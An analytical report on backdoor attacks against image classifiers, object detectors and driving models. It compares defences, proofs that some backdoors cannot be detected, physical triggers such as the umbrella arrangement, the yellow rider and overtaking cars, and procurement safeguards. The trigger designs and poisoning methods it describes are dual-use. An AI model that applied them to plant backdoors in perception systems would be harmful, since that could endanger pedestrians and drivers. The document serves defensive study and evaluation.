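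In the smallest attack, which used 2,000 poisoned images, the repairs lowered the ASR from 80.1% to between 70.1% and 73.9%. With 8,000, no repair lowered it by more than 0.4 points. The extra poisoned images made the backdoor harder to remove as well as more successful.

A large model and a small supply of trusted images could make any backdoor hard to remove, however many targets it has, so the number of targets may not be the main reason for these results. The attack with random squares, which doesn't use the shared codes, was just as resistant at 8,000 images. Schneider and colleagues also note that earlier work by Lukas and Kerschbaum found that backdoored ImageNet-1K models were robust against such defences.

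Fine-tuning was more effective with more clean data. With about 40% of the clean training set (512,466 images), it removed the weaker backdoor completely within the same limit on accuracy loss, but most users could not check that many images by hand. A defender willing to lose more accuracy could also reduce the ASR further, and the trade-off was roughly linear.

### Who runs the tests

All the results so far come from papers that introduce an attack. The attack's designers choose and configure the defences and decide when one has failed, and they have an interest in the attack surviving. Some of their conclusions are poorly supported by their own numbers or by those in the other papers.

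Doan and colleagues call fine-pruning ineffective against Marksman, but they describe only the pruning and not the fine-tuning that should follow. In tests by Chow and colleagues, pruning alone left Marksman's attack success rate at 99.98%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 5.48%. Fine-tuning alone worked about as well, so Doan and colleagues seem to have left out the step that weakens the attack. Chow and colleagues had a reason to show that Marksman is fragile, since it was the main competitor to their own attack, Imperio.

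Doan and colleagues also dismiss adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes the neurons where small changes most easily disturb the model's output. But on CIFAR-10, ANP substantially weakened Marksman, reducing its ASR from 100% to 64.7% while leaving clean accuracy at 93.8%, within a point of the original. On the German traffic signs, the ASR fell to 65.1%, though clean accuracy also dropped to 89.0%.

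Doan and colleagues' test of NAD on CIFAR-10 left a clean accuracy of 36.5%. Schneider and colleagues lost no more than 2% when they used NAD on ImageNet-1K, so the low accuracy may be due more to the settings than to the method. Doan and colleagues admit that their experiments "do not reasonably or effectively evaluate the performance of our approach", because no defence at the time was designed for such an attack.

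Changing a defence's settings can also be justified. Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate that Anti-Backdoor Learning uses for unlearning because the published value badly damaged clean models. But the lower rate could also weaken the defence, and readers can't tell how much without results for both rates. Schneider and colleagues took their settings from a study that had optimised them for removing a BadNets backdoor from an ImageNet model, which is at least a fair starting point for testing the defence against a patch trigger.

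### DeBackdoor: looking for any trigger that works

Popovic and colleagues designed DeBackdoor for a developer who has received a single model, can only submit images and read the outputs, and has a few clean images to test with. The method searches for a trigger with a high ASR. If it finds one, it reports a backdoor regardless of the results for the other classes, which avoids the weakness in Neural Cleanse's outlier test.

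The ASR itself is hard to optimise, because a slightly better trigger may not change the label of any test image. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth version. For an image x with a candidate trigger and a target t, let d(x) be the model's probability for t minus its highest probability for any other class. The score is the average of

1 / (1 + exp(−λ d(x)))

over the test images, where λ controls how sharply the score rises as the target overtakes its rivals. The score goes up whenever a change to the trigger moves the model towards t, even if no label changes yet.

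The search uses simulated annealing, which starts with a random trigger and changes it step by step. It always keeps a change that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger.

An all-to-all backdoor sends all images of a given class to the same wrong label. The developer therefore runs the search on images from one class at a time, since the backdoor has a single target within each class. Popovic and colleagues tested this on two attacks, WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and LIRA, whose generator adds faint noise. The table gives the average score of the best trigger found, as a percentage.

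| All-to-all backdoor | Dataset | Models without a backdoor | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 28.8 | 97.8 |
| WaNet | German signs | 46.9 | 99.7 |
| WaNet | Handwritten digits | 48.1 | 99.5 |
| LIRA | CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 67.8 |
| LIRA | German signs | 10.2 | 59.3 |
| LIRA | Handwritten digits | 16.0 | 97.5 |

DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.00 in all six cases, meaning every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one. But a developer with a single model has nothing to rank it against and must choose a threshold in advance. Popovic and colleagues use 95% for WaNet, and at that level a typical LIRA model for CIFAR-10 or the German signs would pass as clean. A threshold of 50% would separate all the backdoored averages in the table from the clean ones, but the averages don't show how often individual models would be misclassified.

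DeBackdoor also detected cBaN, the conditional generator from 2020, for every number of triggers tested. Two other methods, AEVA and B3D, got better at detecting it as the number of triggers grew. Popovic and colleagues explain that a detector only has to find one trigger, so having more of them makes detection easier. This fits poorly with their explanation that AEVA and B3D fail on all-to-all backdoors because both methods look for one outlying class. Perhaps the cBaN models had too few targets for the outlier to disappear, or perhaps outlier tests are less fragile than the ten-class example suggests.

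Flexible control gives defenders more chances to find the backdoor. A full-target backdoor has to contain a working trigger for every class, and a search that finds any one of them exposes the whole backdoor.

Marksman, Imperio and the attack by Schneider and colleagues are not among the eight attacks in the evaluation. DeBackdoor may be able to detect Marksman, because LIRA also adapts its trigger to each image, and DeBackdoor detected it by finding a fixed noise pattern that worked on many images. Popovic and colleagues think such patterns are a by-product of planting the backdoor. Imperio's triggers work on any image, so they should be even easier to search for, but both predictions need testing.

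The search also takes longer with more classes. On small images, it took up to about a minute per class on one graphics processor, or around 18 hours for 1,000 classes. Checking the German signs for all-to-all backdoors means trying 1,806 pairs of classes. If each pair took the 15 seconds that Popovic and colleagues report for a WaNet search on a sign classifier, the check would take more than seven hours. A developer could divide the work among several processors.

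DeBackdoor's main limitation is that the developer must specify which kinds of trigger to look for, such as patches, blended patterns or warps. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which can miss an attack unlike any in its database. A generic template is sometimes enough, as patches were for cBaN. The method can also raise false alarms if the search allows large triggers. A 10 × 10 patch on a 28 × 28 picture of a digit can overwrite the digit, so even clean models appeared to have working triggers.

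### Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense

A defender who finds a backdoor still has to remove it. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of fine-tuning that tries to reverse the shift a trigger causes in the network's activations. The defender needs the backdoored model and a small set of clean images, typically about 5% of the training data.

The method averages the network's internal features over the clean images of each class, which gives each class c a typical position, or prototype, P_c. If the backdoor's target is t, a trigger should push an image of class c roughly in the direction

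V_c = P_t − P_c.

The defender doesn't have the trigger, so can't measure the push directly. But A and colleagues found that in the network's later layers the push lines up well with V_c, which depends only on clean images. They fine-tune the model with an extra loss term that discourages movement in the direction of V_c.

The basic version has to know the target class t, which A and colleagues suggest inferring with Neural Cleanse. It therefore has the same outlier problem, since Neural Cleanse can't single out t if ten classes have equally small patches. A full-target backdoor also has no single target class. A stop sign image could move towards any of 42 other classes, and discouraging all these directions at once might interfere with ordinary classification.

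A and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't need the target class and performs similarly to the basic one, and a variation for targets that aren't fixed. The eight main test attacks they list include patches, blended patterns, warps and natural triggers such as sunglasses, but no attack that lets the attacker choose among all the classes. The method's strength is working across many kinds of trigger, which is a separate problem from handling many targets.

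### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Popovic and colleagues argue that their search relies on a principle that attackers can't easily break, since every backdoored model must have a trigger with a high ASR. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trigger can exist without any practical search being able to find it.

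Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a routine to the classifier. This routine reads some details of the input as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The attacker can slightly change any input so that it contains a valid signature.

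If the signature scheme is secure, a user who can only submit inputs can't feasibly find even one on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. DeBackdoor's search would fail too, because a nearly correct signature has no more effect than a random one, so the score wouldn't improve as the search got closer to a valid signature. However, the proof doesn't cover a user who can inspect the model's internals, where the signature-checking routine might be visible.

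The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The attacker trains the model in the normal way but picks the random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a simple network with one random hidden layer.

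If their assumptions hold, these proofs show that no efficient test can detect every possible backdoor. They don't show that existing attacks are undetectable. Marksman and Imperio train every layer of a deep network, and neither uses cryptography to hide its trigger. The constructions in the proofs are for classifiers with two classes, so an attacker who changes the output has only one alternative. With more classes, the signed message could presumably also specify the target, and a full-target backdoor would then be no easier to detect than one with a fixed target.

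A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how to do this for some problems. The defender gives the model many randomised inputs related to the suspect one and works out the right answer from the responses, so the attacker's input never reaches the model. The proof requires the true labels to follow a suitable mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and there is no obvious reason why the labels of street scenes should do so.

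In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who only has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives, rather than judge the model in advance. The attacker has to make the backdoor work for a trigger picked at random. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any family of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size.

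## From altered image files to real cameras and roads

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model. In most experiments so far, researchers added the trigger to an image file and gave that file to the model. An attacker who wants to fool a car has to either change the digital image after the camera captures it or place something in the scene beforehand.

### Digital and physical triggers

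An attacker who supplies the image file can easily change it, but an attacker targeting a car would need access to the camera feed or the software that handles it. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers typically can't change a car's camera input directly.

Even with this access, an attacker might not gain much from a backdoor. Without one, someone who controls the camera feed could still erase a pedestrian from the video or replay footage of an empty road. A faint trigger would take less computing and might be harder to spot in a recording, but breaking into the vehicle would still be the main difficulty.

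A physical trigger needs no access to the vehicle, but it gives the attacker control over much less of the image. Marksman, Imperio and AnywhereDoor rely on faint changes to pixels throughout the image. An attacker beside a road cannot change the sky, tarmac and traffic that precisely, and a cloud covering the sun can change the scene's brightness by more than these triggers do.

*DETOUR* adds that changes in light, the properties of printed materials and objects in the way can weaken a blended trigger, and that cameras may not capture very faint changes. The camera's processing can remove more of the pattern. JPEG compression alone stopped Marksman, but not Imperio.

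Distance is another problem. If an object has width W and is Z metres from a camera with focal length f, its width in the image is roughly

w = fW / Z.

A sticker on a road sign is six times as wide in the image at 10 metres as at 60 metres, and covers 36 times the area. It also looks narrower from the side. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks with a fixed trigger become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differs from what the model saw in training. *DETOUR* tested different patch sizes on a DETR detector trained with a 50-pixel patch. The attack success rate (ASR) was 87% at the original size, about 70% when the patch was twice as wide, and below 10% when it was a fifth as wide.

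Choosing a new target is also slower on a road, because the attacker has to replace one physical trigger with another before the car arrives. With an image file, the attacker only has to generate a different pattern and add it to the image. *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink as a more flexible trigger for traffic signs, notes that ordinary physical triggers affect targets indiscriminately and make it hard to control when the attack happens. The attacker also has to return to remove the object, which increases the risk of being caught.

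None of this rules out a physical backdoor with several targets, each with its own sticker. The experiments below address the more basic question of whether physical triggers work reliably on detectors.

### Road signs filmed from a moving car

The photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note in *BadNets* showed that a physical trigger can work, but it was a single sign near the researchers' office. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Bao Gia Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much harder test. The team, which is not the one behind Marksman, recorded 44 videos totalling more than 32,000 frames, some from a phone on a car's dashboard and others from a drone flying about 20 metres above moving cars. They drove past the signs at 30 to 80 km/h and filmed them from 10 to 60 metres away. At 80 km/h, a car covers those 50 metres in just over two seconds.

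Their main finding was that the usual way of poisoning data, pasting a picture of the trigger into training images, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, even though it works on classifiers. One likely reason is that a classifier usually receives a cropped picture of the sign at a standard size, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, where the trigger may be only a few pixels wide. *BadDet+* also cites this gap between synthetic and physical triggers as a limitation of earlier attacks on detectors.

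The team then designed a poisoning method for detectors and found it "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. A detector can therefore be vulnerable even if an earlier attack with pasted triggers failed, because the attacker may succeed by preparing the data better.

The attack's targets are fixed, however. Bao Gia Doan and colleagues use the trigger to make a detector label eight kinds of sign, including "stop", "give way" and "keep left", as the same 110 km/h speed limit. They also make it label cars as motorcycles. In separate demonstrations, they make signs disappear from the detector's output. An attacker can choose which sign to put a sticker on, but none of these demonstrations uses different stickers to select different wrong signs or to switch between mislabelling and disappearance.

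### A mug that works anywhere in the picture

*DETOUR* tries to make a trigger work at different sizes, positions and viewing angles. The trigger is an ordinary mug, which the researchers photographed from several sides and inserted at many positions in the training images. *DETOUR* assumes an attacker who controls training and publishes the finished model for others to download.

The table compares this attack with a BadNets patch that always appeared in the top-left corner during training. The detector is DETR and the images come from MSCOCO. For each attack, it gives the ASR with the trigger in that corner and the average ASR over positions across the whole image.

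| Effect | BadNets, corner | BadNets, all positions | DETOUR, corner | DETOUR, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything "person" | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Give every object the next label | 84.8% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Remove one class | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Remove everything | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |
| Invent objects of one class | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
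| Invent objects of any class | 100% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

The two attacks work about equally well when the trigger is in the corner, but averaged over all positions and effects, the BadNets patch reaches only 20.5%, compared with 91.4% for the mug. A test that always puts the trigger in its training position would miss this difference, which matters on a road because the attacker can't control where the trigger appears in the image.

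Each of the six effects seems to come from a separate model, because accuracy on clean images differs from row to row. If so, an attacker would have to choose before training whether to make the model miss people or detect people who aren't there. AnywhereDoor offers that choice within a single model, but it uses faint patterns that would be hard to deliver through a camera.

The researchers also tested the attack only on digitally altered images, which they made by inserting photographs of a real mug into existing pictures. The results cover changes in size, position and angle, but not motion blur, shadows or the way a camera would record the mug and its surroundings together. Most data-poisoning attackers would be unable to achieve the high poisoning rates used, 30% for mislabelling and 70% for disappearance. The success rates for mislabelling may also be too high, because one of the paper's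 definitions counts a whole image as a success if a single object gets the wrong label.

### A person under an umbrella

The trigger in *CIS-BA* is a spatial relation between two objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, rather than a sticker or pattern. A detector already learns where objects are, so the attacker can define the trigger as a rule about their bounding boxes. In this example, the umbrella's box covers the full width of the top of the person's box. Any person and any umbrella in that arrangement should activate the backdoor.

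The attacker only has to change labels. In the experiments, 1,779 of the 118,287 training images in MSCOCO, or 1.5%, already contained the right arrangement. The researchers relabelled the person in these images as a stop sign or deleted the person's box. A company that outsources its labelling could receive such data without any image looking altered.

They tested the backdoored detectors on nine videos they filmed with a phone, using real people and umbrellas. Six videos varied the lighting, the viewing angle and the distance, which ranged from 1 to 17 metres. The average ASR for these was between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the effect and the detector (YOLOv3 or the newer YOLOv8). In the other three videos, the person moved the umbrella in and out of the trigger arrangement, and the average ASR was between 95.4% and 98.0%.

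These are strong results for a physical trigger, although the footage is limited. The nine videos contain 17,100 frames at 60 frames a second, which is less than five minutes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The videos show only a few people and umbrellas in a few places, so they can't represent all the pedestrians a car would meet.

The videos also contain frames with the umbrella in the wrong position, which serve as a rough control. The backdoor fired by mistake in 0.5% to 3.9% of these frames on average. In the worst video, YOLOv8 mislabelled the person in 11.0% of them. Most errors in that video happened when the umbrella was close to the edge of the permitted positions, so the detector had learned the rule well but not exactly.

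CIS-BA can attack both objects at once, for example by relabelling the person and making the umbrella vanish, but the attacker chooses the combination when changing the labels. The researchers trained different models for different effects. At inference time, the person holding the umbrella can switch the attack on and off but can't choose what it does.

The trigger can also occur without the attacker. On a rainy day, a backdoored detector would fail to recognise many ordinary pedestrians. This would make the backdoor more dangerous to the public and less useful for attacking a particular car, and the failures might lead the manufacturer to discover the backdoor.

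*Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (2025) describes about 11,800 annotated images in which everyday T-shirts and hats are triggers that make a person's box disappear. *Phantom* uses interactions between objects to disrupt the step in which a detector discards duplicate boxes. It reports mislabelled, misplaced, missing and invented objects, and reports that the attack also works in physical environments. Producing several effects doesn't show that an attacker can choose among them in one trained model. *DETOUR* and *CIS-BA*, for example, use separate models for different effects.

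### From a wrong box to a wrong manoeuvre

In a conventional driving system, a detector's error affects the car only if it persists through three later steps. A tracker first links the detector's boxes across successive frames to follow the same pedestrian over time. A prediction module then estimates where the pedestrian will go, and a planner decides whether to brake or steer.

Tracking makes brief errors less harmful. Suppose a tracker forgets a pedestrian only after the detector misses that person in ten frames in a row. AnywhereDoor hid objects of a chosen class from Faster R-CNN 54.1% of the time on MSCOCO. If frames were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row at that rate would be 0.541¹⁰, or about 0.2%. At 98.8%, the lower of CIS-BA's average ASRs for disappearance in the first six videos, it would be 89%. A trigger that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so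 the 0.2% figure is likely too low. Still, an ASR measured on single images can be a very poor guide to what a car would do.

Whether an attack changes how the car drives also depends on the type of error. To hide a pedestrian, the attack may have to keep working until the car is too close to stop, while an invented obstacle only has to last long enough to make the planner brake. Mislabeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign might have no effect if the car's map shows the stop sign. A pedestrian missing from the camera's output might still show up on radar or on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. How much these extra sources help depends on how the system resolves disagreements between them and the camera.

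### BadDreamer: a rider missing from the predicted future

Some newer driving systems replace part of this chain with a video world model, which uses recent camera frames to predict what the road will look like next. A second network, the action module, uses the world model's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in the world model to see whether the resulting error would carry over to the planned path.

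The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. In the poisoned clips, the rider appears in the four frames the model receives but not in the four it has to predict, so the model learns to predict a clear road whenever this rider appears. The researchers made the clips from real footage of a road without a rider, adding one to the earlier frames and leaving the later frames unedited. They also left the action module's training data unaltered.

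The table shows how often the rider was missing from every predicted frame, how often the planned path continued forward when the car should have slowed or stopped, and how often both happened in the same clip. Poisoned clips made up 5% of the backdoored model's fine-tuning data.

| Model and object in the road | Missing from the prediction | Path continues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
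| Backdoored model, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Backdoored model, blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Backdoored model, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

When the rider is missing from the prediction, the action module nearly always plans to continue. The rider was missing in 92.5% of clips. In 86.2% of all clips, the rider was missing and the planned path was unsafe, which is about 93% of the clips with a missing rider. An attacker can therefore cause a dangerous plan without tampering with the action module.

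The backdoor also seems to affect objects that resemble the trigger. The backdoored model's combined failure rate was 24.6% for a blue rider, about twice the clean model's rate for a yellow one. The paper doesn't give the clean model's results for blue riders, which would allow a firmer comparison. If the effect is real, a manufacturer might notice it by testing the model on many kinds of cyclists, even without knowing the trigger.

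Shuai and colleagues edited the riders into footage from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. No car moved in response to the plans, so the experiment measured unsafe paths, not collisions. It used only the front camera and one driving system. The test set also appears to be small, since all but one of the rates for the yellow rider are multiples of 1/80, within rounding.

The backdoor can only make the model miss the rider. The attacker can choose when to send a rider towards a car, but can't use the same model to make the car swerve or brake instead. The attack would also endanger the rider, because the car would fail to avoid them. In a city where couriers already wear yellow, they could trigger the backdoor without any attacker present.

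### Other cars as the trigger

Chen and colleagues use the movements of other vehicles as a trigger. In one version, the victim's car suddenly turns left when two cars overtake it at the same time, one on each side. The attacker can drive normally until the right moment, so they can control the timing much better than with a sticker on a sign.

All the driving took place in the MetaDrive simulator. The driving agent received information such as its own speed and heading, along with lidar-style readings of its surroundings, but no camera images. The experiment therefore tests a driving system's decision-making but not its vision. In a real car, the perception software would first have to track both overtaking vehicles accurately.

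The attacker poisons 10% of the driving data used to train the agent but does not control the training itself. With the two overtaking cars as the trigger and a left turn as the target action, the main agent failed to reach its destination in all 100 test drives at each of three difficulty levels. With a more complicated trigger, in which one car brakes while another overtakes, agents failed in 90% of easy drives, 73% of medium ones and 56% of hard ones. Without a trigger, the same agents failed in 0%, 34% and 21% of drives, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the failures in medium and hard drives.

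Ordinary traffic could set off such a backdoor. When Chen and colleagues trained an agent only on normal driving and on the trigger, manoeuvres similar to the trigger, such as a single car overtaking, made it fail every time. After they added examples of these manoeuvres with the correct response, the failure rate on them fell to between 0% and 11%, while the real trigger still worked.

Each poisoned agent tested had only one predefined target action, either a sudden left turn or sudden braking, so an attacker who had planted the left turn could not trigger braking later. One defence, smoothing the recorded trajectories before training, reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the target was braking, but left them at 100% when it was a left turn.

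### Moving obstacles without a backdoor

An attacker may be able to cause dangerous errors without planting anything. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, studied stereo cameras, which use two lenses to estimate distance. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far apart its two positions are, a quantity called the disparity. If B is the distance between the lenses and d is the disparity in pixels, the distance to the point is

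Z = fB / d.

If a camera's fB is 100, a point 20 metres away has a disparity of 5 pixels. If the software matches the point to the wrong place and measures 10 pixels instead, it will put the point 10 metres away. Repeating patterns such as stripes make this mistake more likely because several matches seem equally good.

On one commercial camera, Bhupathiraju and colleagues could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found similar weaknesses in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with lidar. In a driving test with real equipment, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. They tested speeds of up to 40 km/h in simulation.

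The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, causing the system behind it to judge part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said such errors can also happen naturally, for example with the stripes of a fence. The team developed defences for both traditional algorithms and neural networks.

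Unlike any of the physical backdoors above, this attack lets the attacker choose at the time of the attack whether the same obstacle seems closer or farther away, by changing the pattern. It needs no access to the training data or the model, so planting a backdoor would be much extra work for someone who only wants a car with stereo cameras to brake suddenly.

A backdoor could still help an attacker with other goals. The stereo attack changes an obstacle's estimated distance but not its label, so it can't make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and it doesn't apply to single-camera systems. A backdoor can make a model respond to an ordinary-looking object with errors that an untampered model would rarely make. If a manufacturer installed the same backdoored model in thousands of cars, one trigger could work on all of them.

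However, the attacker has to get into the supply chain long before the attack, and a software update could remove the backdoor before anyone uses it. The physical experiments also suggest that the attacker would be limited to one or two effects chosen in advance. Marksman and AnywhereDoor demonstrated control over hundreds of targets, but that control has so far depended on digital access to the image.

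### Opportunity and evidence of real attacks

All the attacks in this section are researchers' own experiments. The papers that discuss how a real attacker might get in describe opportunities, not known incidents. Chen and colleagues point out that companies routinely pay outsiders to label driving data. For example, the makers of nuScenes and PandaSet credit the labelling company Scale AI, and the makers of BDD100K used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *CIS-BA* also assumes a dishonest labeller, while *DETOUR* assumes that a developer downloads a finished detector from an attacker.

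These practices make an attack plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a deployed perception system. A lack of public cases would not be strong evidence that no one has, because a backdoor could easily pass for an ordinary mistake. Even the clean world model in *BadDreamer* lost the yellow rider in 18.8% of clips. If a car failed to brake for a cyclist, investigators would need the exact model version and the original camera recording, and would have to test whether the error disappeared when they removed the suspected trigger.

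## Testing, procurement and regulation of safety-critical perception

A company that buys a perception model usually checks its accuracy on private test images before accepting it. If none of those images contain the trigger, the only sign of a backdoor will be a small loss of accuracy.

### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

To notice that loss, the buyer would have to know how the same model would have scored without a backdoor. Marksman cost a traffic-sign classifier 1.0 point of clean accuracy and left it at 97.9%. If p is the accuracy and n the number of test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

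√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 private images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.45 points, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.9 points either way, nearly as large as the accuracy loss from the backdoor. Testing on all 12,630 test images in the German dataset reduces the standard error to 0.13 points, but this doesn't help much, because two training runs without a backdoor can also differ by about a point, and a buyer who asked for 97% accuracy would accept either model.

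Some backdoors have little effect on a model's accuracy on clean inputs. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li and colleagues compared backdoored and unattacked models on five datasets. The backdoored models' average clean accuracy ranged from 1.8 percentage points below that of the unattacked models to 0.5 points above it. Because fine-tuning activates this backdoor, a buyer should test the model again after fine-tuning.

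Acceptance tests are more likely to catch a backdoor when its trigger is an ordinary scene. The person-under-umbrella arrangement in *CIS-BA* already appeared in 1.5% of the MSCOCO training images, so a test set of 5,000 similar images would contain about 75 examples. Missing the person in all 75 would barely change the average score, but a tester who scored those scenes separately would see the failure. Scoring scenes separately would not reveal Marksman or AnywhereDoor, because their faint trigger patterns don't occur in ordinary footage.

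### Safety cases and a choice of failures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers can account for a known failure in a safety case by working out its consequences and adding a safeguard. For example, a map that records stop signs guards against a detector that mislabels them, but not against one that misses a pedestrian.

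An attacker who can choose the error can also match it to the situation. Let h(e, s) be the harm that error e causes in situation s. A backdoor with one fixed error causes an average harm of E[h(e, s)] over the situations in which the attacker might use it. If the attacker can pick the worst error each time, the average becomes

E[max_e h(e, s)],

which is never smaller than the average for any single error.

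Suppose an attack is equally likely to happen at a pedestrian crossing or on an empty motorway with a lorry close behind. In this hypothetical example, missing an object causes 10 units of harm at the crossing and none on the motorway. Falsely detecting an obstacle causes none at the crossing, where the car should stop anyway, and 6 on the motorway. The average harm is then 5 for a backdoor that can only hide objects, 3 for one that can only create false obstacles, and 8 for one that can do either. A safety case that examined the two failures separately would underestimate the harm from a backdoor that can cause both.

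So far, this matters mainly where an attacker can alter the digital image.

Testing for one failure at a time has a similar weakness. A developer who finds a trigger that makes the model label stop signs as "keep right" has proved that the model contains a backdoor, but doesn't know whether other triggers can produce the other 41 wrong labels. Training the model to ignore that trigger could leave any others in place. Rejecting the model is safer, and the developer should also investigate anything else from the same supplier or dataset.

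### Which attacker each measure stops

A manufacturer has several other defences, and each one blocks a different route.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and signed models | Someone who swaps or edits the file after release | A supplier who plants the backdoor before signing |
| In-house training on controlled data | A malicious training provider or model publisher | Insiders, dishonest labellers and poisoned outside data |
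| Screening downloaded models | Backdoors with triggers that the detector can find | Unfamiliar triggers and dormant backdoors |
| Protecting the camera feed | Patterns added after the camera captures the image | Objects placed in the scene |
| Independent sensors | Errors confined to one sensor or model | Errors shared through a supplier or dataset |
| Consistency checks over time | Brief or flickering errors | Errors that last as long as the attacker needs |
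| Fallback planner | A dangerous plan based on one faulty output | Errors that also reach the fallback's inputs |

A digital signature lets the buyer confirm that a file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it. It doesn't show that the supplier was honest, and it doesn't protect the weights once they are loaded into memory. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that plant or activate a backdoor by flipping bits in memory, in one case a single bit, and recommend hardware integrity checks as well as records of where a model came from.

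Training in-house rules out attacks by an outside training provider, but not by the people who supply or label the data. Independently relabelling a small random sample could expose many of their attacks. Relabelling 1% of the training images in *CIS-BA*, or about 1,180, should reveal about 18 of the attacker's changes. Schneider and colleagues' smallest attack poisoned a much lower share of a much larger dataset, but a 1% sample would still contain about 20 poisoned images. Reviewers would have to notice that these errors follow a pattern, since large datasets also contain honest mistakes. This check would miss FFCBA, which leaves every label correct.

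To protect the camera feed, the vehicle's computer must verify that each image came unchanged from the vehicle's own camera. This would block Marksman, Imperio and AnywhereDoor, which give attackers some of the most flexible control over a model's output. The check must cover the whole path to the model, because an attacker who has taken over the computer could alter the image after verification.

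### Sensors, time checks and fallbacks

A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. As an illustration, suppose an umbrella acts as a trigger that makes the camera model miss a pedestrian 99% of the time, while the lidar model misses the same pedestrian 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, both models miss the person in about 1% of cases. But if the company trained the lidar model on labels copied from the camera images, and a dishonest labeller had deleted the labels for people under umbrellas, both models could learn the same error and the joint failure rate could approach 99%. A safety case should therefore trace the data and suppliers behind each sensor as well as count the sensors.

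Backdoors in models that use both ordinary and thermal cameras showed that combining sensors inside one model doesn't make them independent either. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated another way to defeat redundancy, inserting matching false objects into camera and lidar data so that both sensors appear to detect the same things. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) caused a real vehicle to collide using malicious software in the lidar alone, although the cameras were working properly. That attack corrupted a sensor, not a vision model, but it shows that a second sensor is little help if the system relies on the wrong one.

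Checks across video frames look for objects that appear or vanish without a plausible reason. They suit attacks that work in only some frames, but are less effective against an attack as consistent across frames as *CIS-BA*. If the trigger is already active when a pedestrian first comes into view, the system never detects the person, so there is no disappearance for the check to catch.

Abbasi and colleagues warn that runtime checks add delay and false alarms, and that some triggers can evade them. A check that wrongly flags just 0.1% of frames from a camera recording 30 frames a second would raise 108 false alarms an hour. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

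A fallback planner takes over when the main system seems unreliable, for example by slowing or stopping the car. It needs its own information about the road, because a second planner fed by the backdoored world model in *BadDreamer* would probably make the same mistake as the first. If the fallback brakes whenever two sensors disagree, an attacker can stop the car just by causing a disagreement.

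### What TrojAI found about screening models

The most useful evidence on screening comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. Research teams submitted programs that examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan. NIST and other evaluators ran these programs on a mixture of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The evaluators had no attack of their own to promote, unlike the researchers who run the tests in most attack papers.

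The table gives the AUC of the detectors that reconstruct a trigger. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Task and round | Best AUC | Other teams' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | Not listed |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88, 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91, 0.65 |
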